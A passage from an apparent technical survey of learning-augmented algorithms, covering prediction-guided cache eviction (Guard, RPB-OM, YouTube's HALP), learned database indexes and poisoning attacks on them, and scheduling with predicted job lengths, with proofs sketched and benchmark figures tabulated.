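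3. If the page did leave the cache during this phase, Guard treats its return as a sign of a wrong prediction. It reloads the page, protects it until the phase ends, and evicts a random old page that the program has not requested since the phase began.
4. If no such old pages are left when a miss occurs, a new phase starts before Guard handles the miss, and all protection ends.

With perfect predictions, the third step never happens. Suppose a policy evicts page x, and the program requests x again while some page y has stayed in the cache unrequested since the eviction. Evicting y instead would have saved a miss, so an optimal policy never makes this mistake. With perfect predictions, the program has therefore requested every page in the cache by the time it requests x again. No unrequested old pages remain, so a new phase begins. Guard then makes the same decisions as the model and keeps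 its consistency of 1.

In the two-slot example, the first request for c starts a phase in which a and b are old. The model wrongly evicts b. When the program requests b, Guard detects that b was evicted during this phase, so it protects b and evicts a, the only unrequested old page. The cache now holds b and c, and every later request is a hit, so Guard has two misses in total instead of a million.

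The general bound combines two estimates. Let c be the number of different pages that the program requests in a phase and that were not in Guard's cache when the phase began. The optimal policy avoids a miss on any of these pages that it already holds. But both caches are the same size, so for every page that only the optimal policy holds at the start of the phase, there is another that only Guard holds. The program requested that other page during the previous phase, so the optimal policy must have evicted it since then, and it evicts a page only when it misses. Each miss avoided this way is therefore matched by a miss in the previous phase. Over all phases, the optimal policy's misses are at least half the total of c.

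The other estimate concerns chains of evictions, which start when a page that the model wrongly evicted returns. Guard then evicts a random old page, that page returns too, and so on. Because the choice is random, the program requests on average about half of the remaining old pages before the evicted one returns, and those pages are then no longer candidates for eviction. The expected length of a chain therefore grows only logarithmically with k, and Guard's expected number of misses in a phase is at most (H_{k−1} + 1)c. Dividing by c/2 gives a robustness of 2H_{k−1} + 2, about 12.4 for k = 100. Chen and colleagues show that some request sequences reach this bound.

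Guard adds only a constant amount of work per request. Zhao and colleagues note that this excludes the model's prediction time, and that the method relies on the structure of caching, so it does not apply to other problems.

### RPB-OM: a budget for predictions

*Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the factor of 2 in front of H_k. Its algorithm, RPB-OM, builds on OnlineMin, a randomised classical policy with the best possible ratio, H_k. OnlineMin tracks every set of k pages that an optimal policy could be holding, given the requests so far, and always keeps one of these sets in its cache.

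If the program requests a page that belongs to none of the sets, even an optimal policy misses. RPB-OM then follows the prediction when it chooses a page to evict. Following the predictions at these misses is enough to achieve a consistency of 1, and no policy with that consistency can consult the predictions less often.

On any other miss, an optimal policy might have had a hit, so a bad prediction may have caused the miss. In this case, RPB-OM follows the prediction only if it has budget left. Each unavoidable miss resets the budget to a small constant τ, and each further eviction based on a prediction uses one unit. The budget grows by one unit if RPB-OM has gone so long without a miss that OnlineMin would have had at least one on average. When the budget runs out, RPB-OM evicts the page that OnlineMin's random priorities select.

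To bound the cost, the proof tracks the sum of three quantities:

- the number of misses OnlineMin may still incur, on average, before the next unavoidable one
- the expected number of pages by which the two caches differ
- the unused budget

At an unavoidable miss, the three terms rise by at most H_k − 1, 1 and τ respectively, and RPB-OM's cost rises by 1. Between unavoidable misses, the sum of the terms falls by at least as much as RPB-OM's cost rises. The second term accounts for the cost of moving between states. When its budget runs out, RPB-OM does not have to copy OnlineMin's cache, because each miss it handles with OnlineMin's priorities tends to make the two caches more similar.

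The paper states the result as H_k plus a constant, and the terms in the proof add up to H_k + 1 + τ, which is about 7.2 for k = 100 and τ = 1. The bookkeeping takes time proportional to log k per request, compared with constant time for Guard.

The guarantees for a cache with 100 slots are:

| Policy | Consistency | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | uses no predictions | 100 |
| OnlineMin | uses no predictions | 5.2 |
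| Blind following | 1 | unlimited |
| Wei's switching between blind following and LRU | 2 | 200 |
| Guard | 1 | 12.4 |
| RPB-OM with τ = 1 | 1 | 7.2 (5.2 plus a constant) |

So a caching policy can have a consistency of exactly 1 and still have a finite worst-case bound, unlike a deterministic ski-rental policy. Caching involves many small decisions, and the policy can change course after each one, whereas buying skis is irreversible.

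Guard had slightly fewer misses than RPB-OM in tests, despite its weaker bound. Both papers used the same recordings of memory requests from a standard set of processor benchmarks, with 16 slots per cache, and a simple predictor that estimates a page's next request from how often the program has requested it so far. LRU averaged 1.478 times as many misses as the optimum, although its worst-case ratio is 16. With the predictor, blind following averaged 1.261, RPB-OM with τ = 1 averaged 1.220, and Guard averaged 1.203. The papers report identical figures for LRU and for blind following, so their results are comparable.

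### Settings that cost money to change

The same difficulty arises when an operator adjusts a machine repeatedly and each adjustment costs money. For example, the operator of a small local power network may set the output of several generators every few minutes. Let x_t be the settings in period t and f_t(x_t) the running cost, including any penalty for unmet demand. The total cost is the sum over all periods of

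f_t(x_t) + ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖,

where the second term is the cost of changing the settings. The operator knows f_t before choosing x_t, but not the later cost functions. Researchers call this problem smoothed online optimisation.

*Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) adds a black-box AI tool that suggests a setting in each period, with no information about how reliable the suggestion is. The paper's algorithm, Adaptive Online Switching (AOS), alternates between these suggestions and a robust strategy that ignores them. Switching too often leads to a large total penalty for changing settings, while switching too rarely can leave the algorithm following a poor sequence of settings.

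The cost functions need not be convex, so averaging two good settings can produce a bad one. For example, full power and off may both be good settings for a generator, while those in between are bad. The proofs do assume that each f_t has a single best setting, and that the running cost at any other setting exceeds the minimum by at least α times the cost of moving from that setting to the best one.

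AOS can achieve a consistency close to 1 + δ for feasible values of δ, but its robustness bound then grows exponentially in 1/(αδ). Rutten and colleagues prove that deterministic algorithms cannot avoid growth of this kind. For α = 0.5 and a consistency of 1.1, their lower bound on robustness is more than 200 billion, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice. For some combinations of α and δ, no finite robustness is possible.

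The result of Antoniadis and colleagues avoids this growth because it is an average over random draws and leaves the fixed cost of order D/ε outside the ratio. That helps only if the cost of a move is bounded, which it is not in the setting that Rutten and colleagues study.

The trade-off is much better for a single setting with convex costs, such as the output of one generator whose cost curve has no dips. For this case, Rutten and colleagues give another algorithm, with consistency 1 + δ and robustness 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ². At a consistency of 1.1, its robustness is 231, and no algorithm with that consistency can have a robustness below 5. This algorithm also needs no record of earlier periods, whereas AOS has to remember all past suggestions. In the general problem, no algorithm without memory can both benefit from the suggestions and stay robust.

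They also tested AOS on dispatching generators in a local power network, adding noise and distribution shift to the AI tool's suggestions. AOS kept much of the tool's good average performance while limiting the damage from bad suggestions. An operator who needs a useful number in advance would still have to check whether the problem is one of the easier cases.

### Learned caches in use

Most learned caches built for real traffic have measured performance but no proven competitive ratio. *Learning Relaxed Belady for Content Delivery Network Caching* (2020) introduced LRB, which imitates Belady's rule for networks of servers that store web content close to users. When it needs space, LRB samples 64 stored items at random, predicts when each will next be requested, and evicts the one whose predicted request is furthest away. Another policy, Parrot, uses a neural network trained to reproduce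 the evictions Belady's rule would make on recorded requests.

Both follow their predictions without checking them, so the two-slot example applies to them. Parrot also causes its own distribution shift. Its training examples come from caches managed by Belady's rule, but in use its own imperfect evictions determine what the cache contains.

Guard can give both policies a bound of 2H_{k−1} + 2, and on the processor benchmarks it reduced LRB's average from 1.281 to 1.171 times the optimum. But the bound covers the number of misses when all pages are the same size. Content networks store items of different sizes, and their main goal is to reduce missed bytes.

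HALP is a learned cache policy used at large scale in YouTube's content delivery network. Song, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that it has managed the network's main-memory caches since early 2022. They had considered LRB, but estimated that its 64 predictions per eviction would add about 19 percent to processor use.

HALP combines a classical eviction policy, LRU, with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. LRU supplies four items from the end of its queue, and the network chooses which one to evict through three pairwise comparisons, like a knockout tournament. The other three go back to the front of the queue. HALP stores each comparison until a viewer requests one of the two items again, which shows which one was worth keeping. It updates the network after every 1,024 such examples. Limiting the choice to four items reduces computation and keeps the network from evicting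 items that viewers have just requested.

At peak times, HALP reduced missed bytes by an average of 9.1 percent compared with YouTube's previous policy, which ranked items by hand-written rules. It increased processor use by 1.8 percent, but videos started about 1.2 percent faster. The time a disk took to deliver its first byte fell by 3.8 percent on average but rose by up to 5 percent in some places. Song and colleagues suspect that HALP sometimes increases the number of missed items while reducing missed bytes.

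These effects were hard to measure because even machines with identical software differed by up to 10 percent. The engineers compared HALP machines with control machines, and estimated the random variation by comparing two groups that both ran the old policy. In the raw data, about 1.5 percent of racks did worse with HALP, by up to 4 percent. After the engineers removed the estimated random variation, almost no losses remained. That conclusion depends on the statistical distributions they fitted and covers only the traffic of the test period.

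The shortlist does not by itself guarantee a competitive ratio. Suppose a cache has k slots, the model always prefers to keep one item that nobody will request again, and viewers cycle through k other items. At most k − 1 of those items fit in the cache at once, so every cycle has at least one miss, while an optimal policy soon has none. Retraining would probably correct such a model, but Song and colleagues prove no bound on how long that would take. They acknowledge that request patterns could in theory shift in step with the retraining and degrade performance, although they did not observe this at YouTube.

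Their theoretical argument for the design concerns average performance. In a simple statistical model, they find numerically that letting a learned score choose between a heuristic's top two candidates can improve on the heuristic alone, even when the learned score is less accurate than the heuristic. Google's *Preference learning with automated feedback for cache eviction* (2023) still describes it as a challenge to beat robust heuristics reliably outside benchmarks with acceptable computing overhead.

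Other designs use a similar shortlist. *Machine Learning Over Heuristic* (Yang, Berger and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical policy as a filter so that the model makes fewer predictions. *Cold-RL* (Gupta and Bhayani, 2025) applies the idea to the web server NGINX, where a model has only microseconds to choose among the items that have gone longest without a request.

YouTube guards against a failing model by monitoring it in operation. Engineers keep 1 percent of machines on the old policy, and an alert goes off if the machines running HALP start to miss more bytes than this group. The alert can detect harm only after it has begun, and a problem that affects a few locations may not show up in the overall comparison. The delay is tolerable for a cache because a bad eviction causes an extra fetch, and the contents recover soon after switching back to the old policy.

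## Learned indexes: bounding and correcting a model's errors in databases

A database index locates records that are already stored, so its builder can run the model on every stored key in advance and record the largest error. The database can then use this certified error bound to correct each later estimate. This is harder in a cache, where the model's mistakes depend on requests that have not yet arrived and the operator learns of them only after they happen.

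### From an estimate to a record

Suppose a database keeps a billion records in one array, sorted by order number. Some numbers are missing, so order 51,000 is not at position 51,000. For part of the range, the model in a learned index might be the straight line

position ≈ 12,000 + 0.2 · (order number − 50,000).

A lookup of order 51,000 then has three steps:

1. The model estimates position 12,200.
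2. The database reads the stored error bound ε, here 64, and limits the search to positions 12,136 to 12,264.
3. A binary search of these 129 positions finds the record in at most 8 comparisons. A binary search of the whole array can take 30.

If order 51,000 is not in the window, it does not exist, because the builder checked that every existing order falls within its window. A request for all orders from 51,001 onwards is harder to handle if there is no order 51,001, because the builder never tested that number. If the model's estimates never decrease as the keys grow, the estimate for 51,001 lies between those for the nearest stored orders on either side, and the window includes at least one of them, so the search can start there. A neural network whose estimates rise and fall between stored keys does not guarantee this.

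A database can also guard against a wrong error bound by comparing the search key with the keys at both ends of the window and widening the search if it lies outside. The result is then correct as long as the array is sorted, and a bad model only slows the search. ALEX, a learned index designed for frequent updates, stores no error bound. It searches outwards from the estimate in steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it has passed the key, then searches the last interval. Correcting an error of 1,000 positions takes about 20 comparisons.

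Checking every key works because a database holds a finite number of them. A controller that reads continuous sensor values would need a proof over all possible inputs.

### The PGM-index

In the PGM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giorgio Vinciguerra published in 2020, the user chooses the error bound ε in advance. The construction algorithm uses as many straight segments as it needs to meet that bound.

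On a graph with keys on the horizontal axis and their positions on the vertical axis, a segment may cover a run of keys if it passes within ε of every point in the run. The algorithm goes through the keys in order and starts a new segment when no single line can cover both the current run and the next key. It then indexes the first keys of the segments in the same way, level by level, until a single segment remains.

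The number of segments, m, has an upper limit that holds for any set of distinct keys. Any 2ε neighbouring keys occupy 2ε consecutive positions, and a horizontal line through the middle of that range is less than ε from all of them. Every segment except perhaps the last therefore covers at least 2ε keys, so, apart from rounding up,

m ≤ n/(2ε).

For a billion keys and ε = 64, that is at most 7.8 million segments.

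Ferragina and Vinciguerra stated that their algorithm always finds the smallest possible number of segments. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is wrong, and that the number is only guaranteed to be at most 3/2 times the minimum. The mistake affects the promised size of the index, but the error bound and the limit on m still hold.

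A lookup finds the right segment among m and then searches the window, which takes O(log m + log ε) time. In the worst case, this is no faster than binary search. With 7.8 million segments, finding the right one takes up to 23 comparisons and searching the window takes 8 more, for a total of 31.

Real keys often follow long, nearly straight stretches, and then the index needs far fewer segments than the worst-case limit. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) built an index with ε = 128 on 200 million keys from YCSB, a standard database benchmark. It needed 663 segments, compared with a limit of 781,250, so a lookup takes about 19 comparisons instead of 28. On 800 million keys from Amazon, the index needed 268,000 segments, which saves only about two comparisons. But these segments take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 57 for a B+-tree, the usual form of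 B-tree in databases, so a processor can keep much more of the index in its fastest memory.

### What no learned index can promise

A better model cannot remove this worst case. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (Croquevielle, Sokolovskii and Heinis, 2026) proves that if an index divides n keys among K models and then searches around the chosen model's estimate, its worst-case lookup time grows at least in proportion to log(n/K). Most existing designs work this way.

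For a billion keys, an index with K = √n models has about 32,000 models, and log₂(n/K) is about 15, half of log₂ n. It remains half however large the database becomes, so the improvement over a B-tree is at best a constant factor. An index can do better only if K grows almost as fast as n, and it then loses most of its size advantage.

The bound does not apply to every set of keys. If the keys are the numbers from 1 to n, a single line gives every position exactly. Average results are also much better. Croquevielle and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a learned index can answer lookups in constant expected time if the data never change and come from one fixed distribution. Another published design, for growing databases, takes time proportional to log(log n) on average if the distribution stays the same. If the distribution shifts between insertions, answers remain correct, but the proved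 bound rises to the same order as a B-tree's and the theoretical advantage is lost.

### Inserting and deleting records

An insertion moves every later record by one position. If a record is at the edge of its window, a single insertion before it can push it out. A certified error bound therefore holds only for the exact array the builder checked.

The original PGM-index handles insertions by dividing the records into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with its own fixed index. A new record goes into the smallest bucket. If that is full, the database finds the smallest empty bucket, merges the new record and all smaller buckets into it, and builds a new index for it. A lookup in a billion records may have to search about 30 buckets. To delete a record, the database inserts a marker that cancels it at a later merge.

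An update takes O(log n) time on average over a long series of updates. A single insertion can cause the database to rebuild the index for all its records, which is a problem if each operation has a deadline. Deletions can also slow range queries, which may have to pass over many deleted records and their markers. A range query can therefore take time proportional to the largest size the database has ever had, even if it returns nothing.

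Gæde and colleagues solve both problems. Their index changes only the segments near an insertion or deletion, and each segment stores positions relative to its own start, so an insertion doesn't affect the segments after it. Each update takes O(ε + log² n) time in the worst case. The index never keeps two neighbouring segments that one could replace, so it has at most 3/2 times the minimum number of segments. It stores the records in an unsorted array and uses a hash table to locate them. In tests, it had slower updates and used more space than the existing dynamic PGM-index, but it answered range queries faster after many deletions.

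The index must repeatedly test whether one line can cover a run of keys, which is equivalent to asking whether two convex shapes are disjoint. Gæde and colleagues trace 35 years of published algorithms for that question, including one that was incorrect and others described in too little detail to implement. They found no robust modern program for the fast version. A straightforward one can give wrong answers because of rounding, and a proved bound on the algorithm is of little use to an operator whose program implements it incorrectly. Gæde and colleagues wrote their own program, which relies on a simpler test of which way three points turn.

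### Bigtable: letting the model place the records

Prediction errors slow a lookup more on disk than in memory, because a database reads whole blocks from disk and an estimate that is off by one block requires another read. Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, avoided such errors in Bigtable, Google's distributed database, by using the model to determine where to store the records.

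Bigtable keeps its data in read-only files, each divided into blocks. While the database is writing a file, it fits a model f that estimates how many bytes of data come before a key k. If the desired block size is τ, it writes the record into block number

⌊f(k)/τ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A lookup later evaluates the same formula, so it always arrives at the block that holds the record. The model is a straight line, fitted in a single pass. Its estimates never decrease as the keys grow, so the records stay in order and the database can still read a range of them. Keys in Bigtable are text, which the system first converts into numbers in a way that preserves their order. A separate table gives the location of each block on disk.

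With this design, a poor model produces blocks of unequal size. If most keys lie in a narrow part of the range, a straight-line model may put most records into a few enormous blocks. A lookup still needs only one block, but the design sets no upper limit on block size, so reading it could take a long time. The guarantee covers a record's location but not the time needed to fetch it. Later insertions cannot break this guarantee, because new records go into new files with their own models.

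The tests used five servers with 4 gigabytes of memory each and a table of 256 million rows, each holding 1 kilobyte of data. Fifteen client programs each kept 100 read requests open at a time. Compared with Bigtable's standard two-level index, the results were:

| | Looking up one row | Reading 100 consecutive rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 36% lower | 22% lower |
| 99th-percentile latency | 38% lower | unchanged |
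| Mean throughput | 55% higher | 28% higher |

These gains came mostly from reading and decompressing fewer blocks; faster arithmetic contributed little. The standard index is partly on disk, so a lookup usually reads one or two index blocks before the data. The learned index is small enough to make those reads unnecessary.

Abu-Libdeh and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used random integers as keys, which a straight line fits very well if the keys are evenly spread. They report similar improvements in early experiments with other key distributions, but give no figures.

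### MountDB: one read per file

Bigtable's method requires control over how the database divides its files into blocks. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, Vashisth, Kemme and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the file format unchanged. RocksDB, a storage engine widely used by companies such as Meta, Uber and Netflix, collects new records in a small table in memory and writes them to a read-only file on disk when the table is full. MountDB, their modified version of RocksDB, uses learned indexes for both the in-memory table and the files on disk.

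For each file, MountDB fits a PGM-index to the first key of every block, with ε = 1. The estimate is off by at most one block, so MountDB fetches the estimated block and its two neighbours in a single read. A lookup therefore needs at most one read per file. It may still involve several files, because RocksDB keeps older and newer data apart, but a filter lets it skip most files that don't contain the key. MountDB makes the blocks a third of their usual size to avoid fetching three times as much data. In the tests, the middle block held the record in about 78 percent of successful lookups.

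For read-only work, MountDB reached up to 1.77 times the throughput of RocksDB. In a test that forced every file access to go to disk, the two were almost equally fast because the disk accounted for nearly all the time. The method handles only numeric keys.

The table in memory was harder to improve. Vashisth and colleagues replaced its classical index with ALEX+, a version of ALEX that several threads can use at once. With 1 gigabyte of memory, ALEX+ handled up to three times as many writes per second as the classical index. With a realistic limit of 64 megabytes, it was about as fast or slower. At that size, the table filled up and was written to disk every 0.4 seconds, and each new, empty ALEX+ had to learn the distribution of the keys again. It needed about three times that long to reach full speed, and about five times that long on a harder set of keys.

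Their remedy for this cold-start problem is to copy the internal structure of an earlier table, without its records, into each new one. MountDB makes a fresh copy after every ten tables. To test the effect of distribution shift, they inserted 100 million keys while switching between six very different key sets:

| Index for the table in memory | Time for 100 million insertions |
|---|---|
| ALEX+ with a structure renewed every ten tables | 98 seconds |
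| ALEX+ with the first structure kept throughout | 127 seconds |
| ALEX+ starting empty each time | 146 seconds |
| RocksDB's classical index | 161 seconds |

The structure learned from the first, simple keys hurt performance when harder keys arrived. RocksDB's own index was the slowest overall, but its speed hardly changed across key sets.

### Adoption by 2026

Some production systems already use learned indexes, although Vashisth and colleagues write that they "are not yet used in production systems". According to the manual of Manticore Search, an open-source search database, its column storage library uses the PGM-index, and indexes on numeric and text fields are on by default. Sato and colleagues also name Infinity, an open-source database for AI applications, which uses PGM-based structures to filter records.

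It is less clear whether Google uses learned indexes in Bigtable. The 2020 paper reports experiments on a handful of servers and doesn't describe a general release. The abstract of *Twenty years of Bigtable*, a 2026 retrospective by Baltieri, Beran and other Google engineers, covers new features and experience at scale but doesn't mention learned indexes, though this doesn't rule out their use.

Learned indexes were proposed in 2017, but adoption has been slow. Vashisth and colleagues suggest that no learned index yet handles simultaneous updates and permanent storage as well as a B+-tree does, and that many prototypes are too complicated to maintain. In *HIRE*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) blame slow responses in the worst few percent of cases, poor range-query performance and results that vary between workloads. An improvement in average performance may not persuade an operator who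 has promised customers a maximum response time.

### When someone chooses the keys

Many databases store keys that outsiders can influence, such as user names or map coordinates. An attacker who can add records can therefore change the data an index is fitted to, which researchers call poisoning.

Sato and colleagues measured how much an attacker can enlarge a PGM-index by adding keys before the database builds it. They assumed a strong attacker who knows every existing key and the value of ε. Choosing the keys to add took 1 to 15 hours of computation. With ε = 128, adding 10 percent more keys raised the number of segments for the YCSB keys from 663 to 79,800, a factor of 120. The same number of random keys would only have doubled it. On the other eight key sets, the attack increased the number of segments by a factor of 1.46 to 24.5.

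The table gives results for the six datasets that Sato and colleagues classify as real-world. The times before the attack are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Keys | Segments before | Segments after | PGM-index lookup before | PGM-index lookup after | B+-tree lookup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 268,000 | 670,000 | 0.80 µs | 0.96 µs | 0.95 µs |
| OpenStreetMap | 668,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 µs | 1.03 µs | 0.93 µs |
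| Facebook | 256,000 | 374,000 | 0.76 µs | 0.78 µs | 0.80 µs |
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 0.65 µs | 0.79 µs | 0.80 µs |
| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 0.77 µs | 0.85 µs | 0.80 µs |
| Longitudes and latitudes | 58,100 | 138,000 | 0.84 µs | 0.85 µs | 0.80 µs |

The attack breaks none of the guarantees. Every record is still within ε of its estimated position, and the number of segments is still far below n/(2ε), which is about 860,000 for the enlarged YCSB set. But the guarantees don't cover speed relative to a B+-tree. The index had been 17 to 19 percent faster than a B+-tree on the Amazon and YCSB keys, and the attack removed this lead, so an operator who had adopted the index for its speed would have no reason to keep it.

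The PGM-index loses some of its size advantage but is still between 2.6 and 13 times smaller than the B+-tree over the six data sets. On YCSB, the enlarged index takes up 1.2 megabytes and the B+-tree 15.6. The factor of 120 is so large mainly because the original index was tiny.

A larger ε saves more memory on ordinary data, but the index loses a larger share of that saving under attack. For the YCSB keys, the same attack multiplies the number of segments by 11.6 at ε = 16 and by 120 at ε = 128.

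ALEX has no comparable worst-case bound on memory. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, exhausted the memory of servers with 64 to 384 gigabytes by inserting between 423 and 692 copies of a single key. When part of the index becomes too slow, ALEX splits that part's range of keys in half. Identical keys always end up in the same half, so the split doesn't help, and ALEX splits again. Each split can double the size of a table of pointers, and adding memory only delays the crash. This attack works only if the database allows duplicate keys. In the same tests, however, an attack that inserts runs of consecutive, distinct keys exhausted every server's memory on two of the four key sets, with 1,024 and 2,069 insertions.

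Yang and colleagues then changed ALEX to enlarge the slow part instead of splitting it. This stopped the memory attack but made another one worse. Well-chosen insertions now forced ALEX to refit its models repeatedly, and throughput fell by a factor of up to 1,641. The same kind of attack had slowed the unmodified version by a factor of 2.1 to 12, although on two of the four key sets that version ran out of memory before anyone could measure its speed.

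The damage also depends on when an attacker adds the harmful keys. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) tested ALEX on sets of up to a million keys. Harmful keys present when the database built the index slowed lookups by at most 3 percent. Inserting them in batches while the index was in use made lookups take up to 2.8 times as long. An attacker with no knowledge of the index's internal state often ended up doing as much damage as one with full knowledge. These slowdowns are smaller than those Yang and colleagues found, but Jue timed only the lookups, not the insertions.

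The effect also depended on the data and was smallest for Facebook's keys. Jue points out that ordinary growth or a data migration can produce patterns much like those of an attack, so an operator may see the same slowdown even if all its users are trustworthy.

An attacker may also try to learn about the stored keys. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) notes that earlier work extracted such information from a PGM-index by measuring how long its lookups took. A bound on lookup time doesn't prevent this, because the times can still vary below the bound.

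### Defences and what they cost

Removing suspicious keys is difficult because the most damaging ones can lie right next to legitimate keys, so standard statistical methods for ignoring outliers do not apply. Sato and colleagues reject the idea of inserting the harmful keys in advance as dummies. This would leave an attacker with nothing to add, but the index would perform as badly from the start as it would after the attack. They suggest relaxing the error bound in regions that are hard to approximate, using more flexible models there, or moving difficult keys into a separate structure, but they have not tested these options.

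Forbidding duplicate keys in ALEX would stop the attack that uses copies of one key, but not the one that uses distinct keys, and many databases need duplicates. ALEX could also divide the records into equal groups instead of halving the range of keys. Yang and colleagues object that this would undermine the design, because the simple linear models in the upper levels rely on even divisions of the range. More flexible models at the lowest level would take longer to fit and evaluate, which might outweigh the time they save.

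An operator can also plan for the worst case by reserving enough memory for the largest possible number of segments. For the enlarged YCSB set, the limit is 860,000 segments, which take up about 14 megabytes at about 16 bytes per segment in the PGM-index. Reserving that much protects against any choice of keys, but it is nearly as much memory as a B+-tree needs. Sato and colleagues provide a method for calculating a tighter upper limit for a particular database and a given number of added keys. For the YCSB keys with 10 percent more added within the existing range, this limit is 130,000 segments, or about 2 megabytes. On every key set they tested, the calculated limit was less than twice the number of segments their attack produced.

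The last option is to fall back on a classical index. In their original 2017 paper, Kraska and colleagues proposed using a B-tree for any part of the data where the model's error exceeds a threshold. If the keys were impossible to learn, the whole index would consist of B-trees, so its worst case would be close to that of a B-tree. HIRE uses a related idea, combining classical and learned structures in its lowest level. The choice is easy with a PGM-index because the number of segments is known as soon as the index is built. The database can compare this number with a limit before the first lookup and build a B+-tree instead if it is too high.

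## Scheduling with predicted job lengths

Unlike the builder of an index, a scheduler cannot check its predictions in advance, because a job's length is known only when the job finishes.

In the simplest version of the problem, one machine must run n jobs, all available at the start. It can pause a job and resume it later without losing time or progress, and by switching quickly it can run several jobs at once, each at a fraction of full speed. The aim is to minimise the total completion time, which is the sum of the jobs' finishing times.

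### Shortest first and equal sharing

If the scheduler has the job lengths, running the shortest jobs first minimizes the total of their finishing times. Swapping a longer job with a shorter one that runs right after it lowers this total by the difference in their lengths. Jobs of 1, 2 and 6 hours, run in that order, finish after 1, 3 and 9 hours, for a total of 13, compared with 23 in the opposite order.

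A scheduler that doesn't know the job lengths can divide the machine equally among all unfinished jobs. In the optimal schedule, which runs the shortest jobs first, the shorter of any two jobs delays the longer one by its own length, and the longer job doesn't delay the shorter one. With equal sharing, both jobs have had the same amount of processing when the shorter one finishes, so each has delayed the other by the shorter job's length. This doubles the delays but leaves each job's own processing time unchanged, so the total completion time is at most twice the optimum.

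For n jobs of equal length, the ratio is 2 − 2/(n + 1). Wei and Zhang recall that no deterministic algorithm has a lower worst-case ratio. They also note that no useful guarantee is possible if the machine cannot interrupt a job, since it might start with a year-long job while a thousand short ones wait.

### Giving the predicted shortest job a larger share

Running the jobs in order of predicted length is optimal if the order is right, but it has no finite robustness. Kumar and colleagues therefore combine it with equal sharing. They give a share s of the machine to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length and divide the remaining 1 − s equally among all unfinished jobs. A larger s means more trust in the predictions, unlike the trust parameter λ, for which a larger value means less trust.

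Both bounds come from treating the two parts as separate, slower machines. The first part runs the jobs in the predicted order at speed s. Alone, it would take 1/s times as long as a full-speed machine, and any processing the jobs receive from the second part only reduces the work left. With correct predictions, the total completion time is therefore at most 1/s times the optimum. The second part divides its speed of 1 − s equally among the jobs. At full speed, equal sharing gives a total completion time of at most twice the optimum, so at speed 1 − s the total is at most 2/(1 − s) times the optimum, whatever the predictions. With s = 0.8, the consistency is 1.25 and the robustness is 10.

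The consistency bound can be improved because time spent on equal sharing advances jobs that have to run anyway. Kumar and colleagues take this into account and lower the bound to (1 + s)/(2s), or 1.125 for s = 0.8. This bound requires only that the predicted order is correct, so the predicted lengths may be far off.

The rule is also smooth. If every job takes at least one unit of time and the prediction errors add up to η, the ratio is at most (1 + 2η/n)/s. In a simulation with 50 jobs lasting between 1 and 22,352 units, the rule with s = 0.5 did no worse than equal sharing even when the predictions were very poor.

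### The best possible trade-off

To reach a consistency of 1 + ε, this rule needs a robustness of 2 + 1/ε. In October 2026, Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, showed that a much lower robustness is enough and determined the exact limit for deterministic algorithms. If R is the robustness and is greater than 2, the best consistency is

c(R) = R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))).

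A consistency of 1.125 then requires a robustness of only about 3.3 instead of 10. For small ε, the required robustness grows like 1/√ε, so a consistency of 1.01 requires about 10 instead of 102.

The algorithm that achieves this limit tracks the total time jobs have spent unfinished, which rises by the number of unfinished jobs per unit of time. At every moment, it keeps this total at no more than R times the lowest total any schedule could have achieved if every unfinished job ended right then. Every deterministic algorithm with robustness R must do the same, because it can't rule out that all the unfinished jobs will end at that moment. Subject to this constraint, the algorithm gives as much of the machine as possible to the job that the prediction puts next.

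Take ten jobs and R = 3. If the machine ran only the first job for a minute, the cost would be 10 job-minutes. If all jobs then turned out to end at that point, the optimum would be 1, because the other nine would have needed no time at all. The ratio of 10 is too high, so the algorithm gives the first job about 53 percent of the machine and divides the rest among the other nine. When that job finishes, the next one gets about 78 percent. If the jobs are equally long, the algorithm can run each of the remaining eight alone. For ten one-hour jobs, the totals are:

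| Rule | Total completion time in hours | Worst-case ratio for any prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One job after another in the predicted order | 55 (the optimum) | unlimited |
| Benomar and Perchet's algorithm with R = 3 | 60.5 | 3 |
| Kumar and colleagues' rule with s = 1/3 | 77.5 | 3 |
| Equal sharing | 100 | 2 |

The algorithm needs only a predicted order, and no deterministic algorithm can improve on its trade-off even with exact predicted lengths. Randomised algorithms can do better if they have predicted lengths, but their exact limit is unknown.

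In the same month, Li, Christianson and Li (2026) published *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, which presents an algorithm that comes close to the limit and has a bound for each number of jobs. The algorithm is brittle because it returns to equal sharing at the first prediction error, however small. Li and colleagues also offer a version that tolerates small errors but is slightly less robust.

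No one has yet shown whether Benomar and Perchet's algorithm is smooth. In their simulations with 100 jobs and R = 3, its total completion time was 1.03 to 1.09 times the optimum with accurate predictions. In one test with moderate noise the ratio was 1.53, compared with about 1.96 for equal sharing on such jobs. When the noise made the order almost random and a few jobs were very long, the algorithm did worse than the more cautious ones, but its ratio stayed below the guaranteed limit of 3.

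### Placing virtual machines at Google

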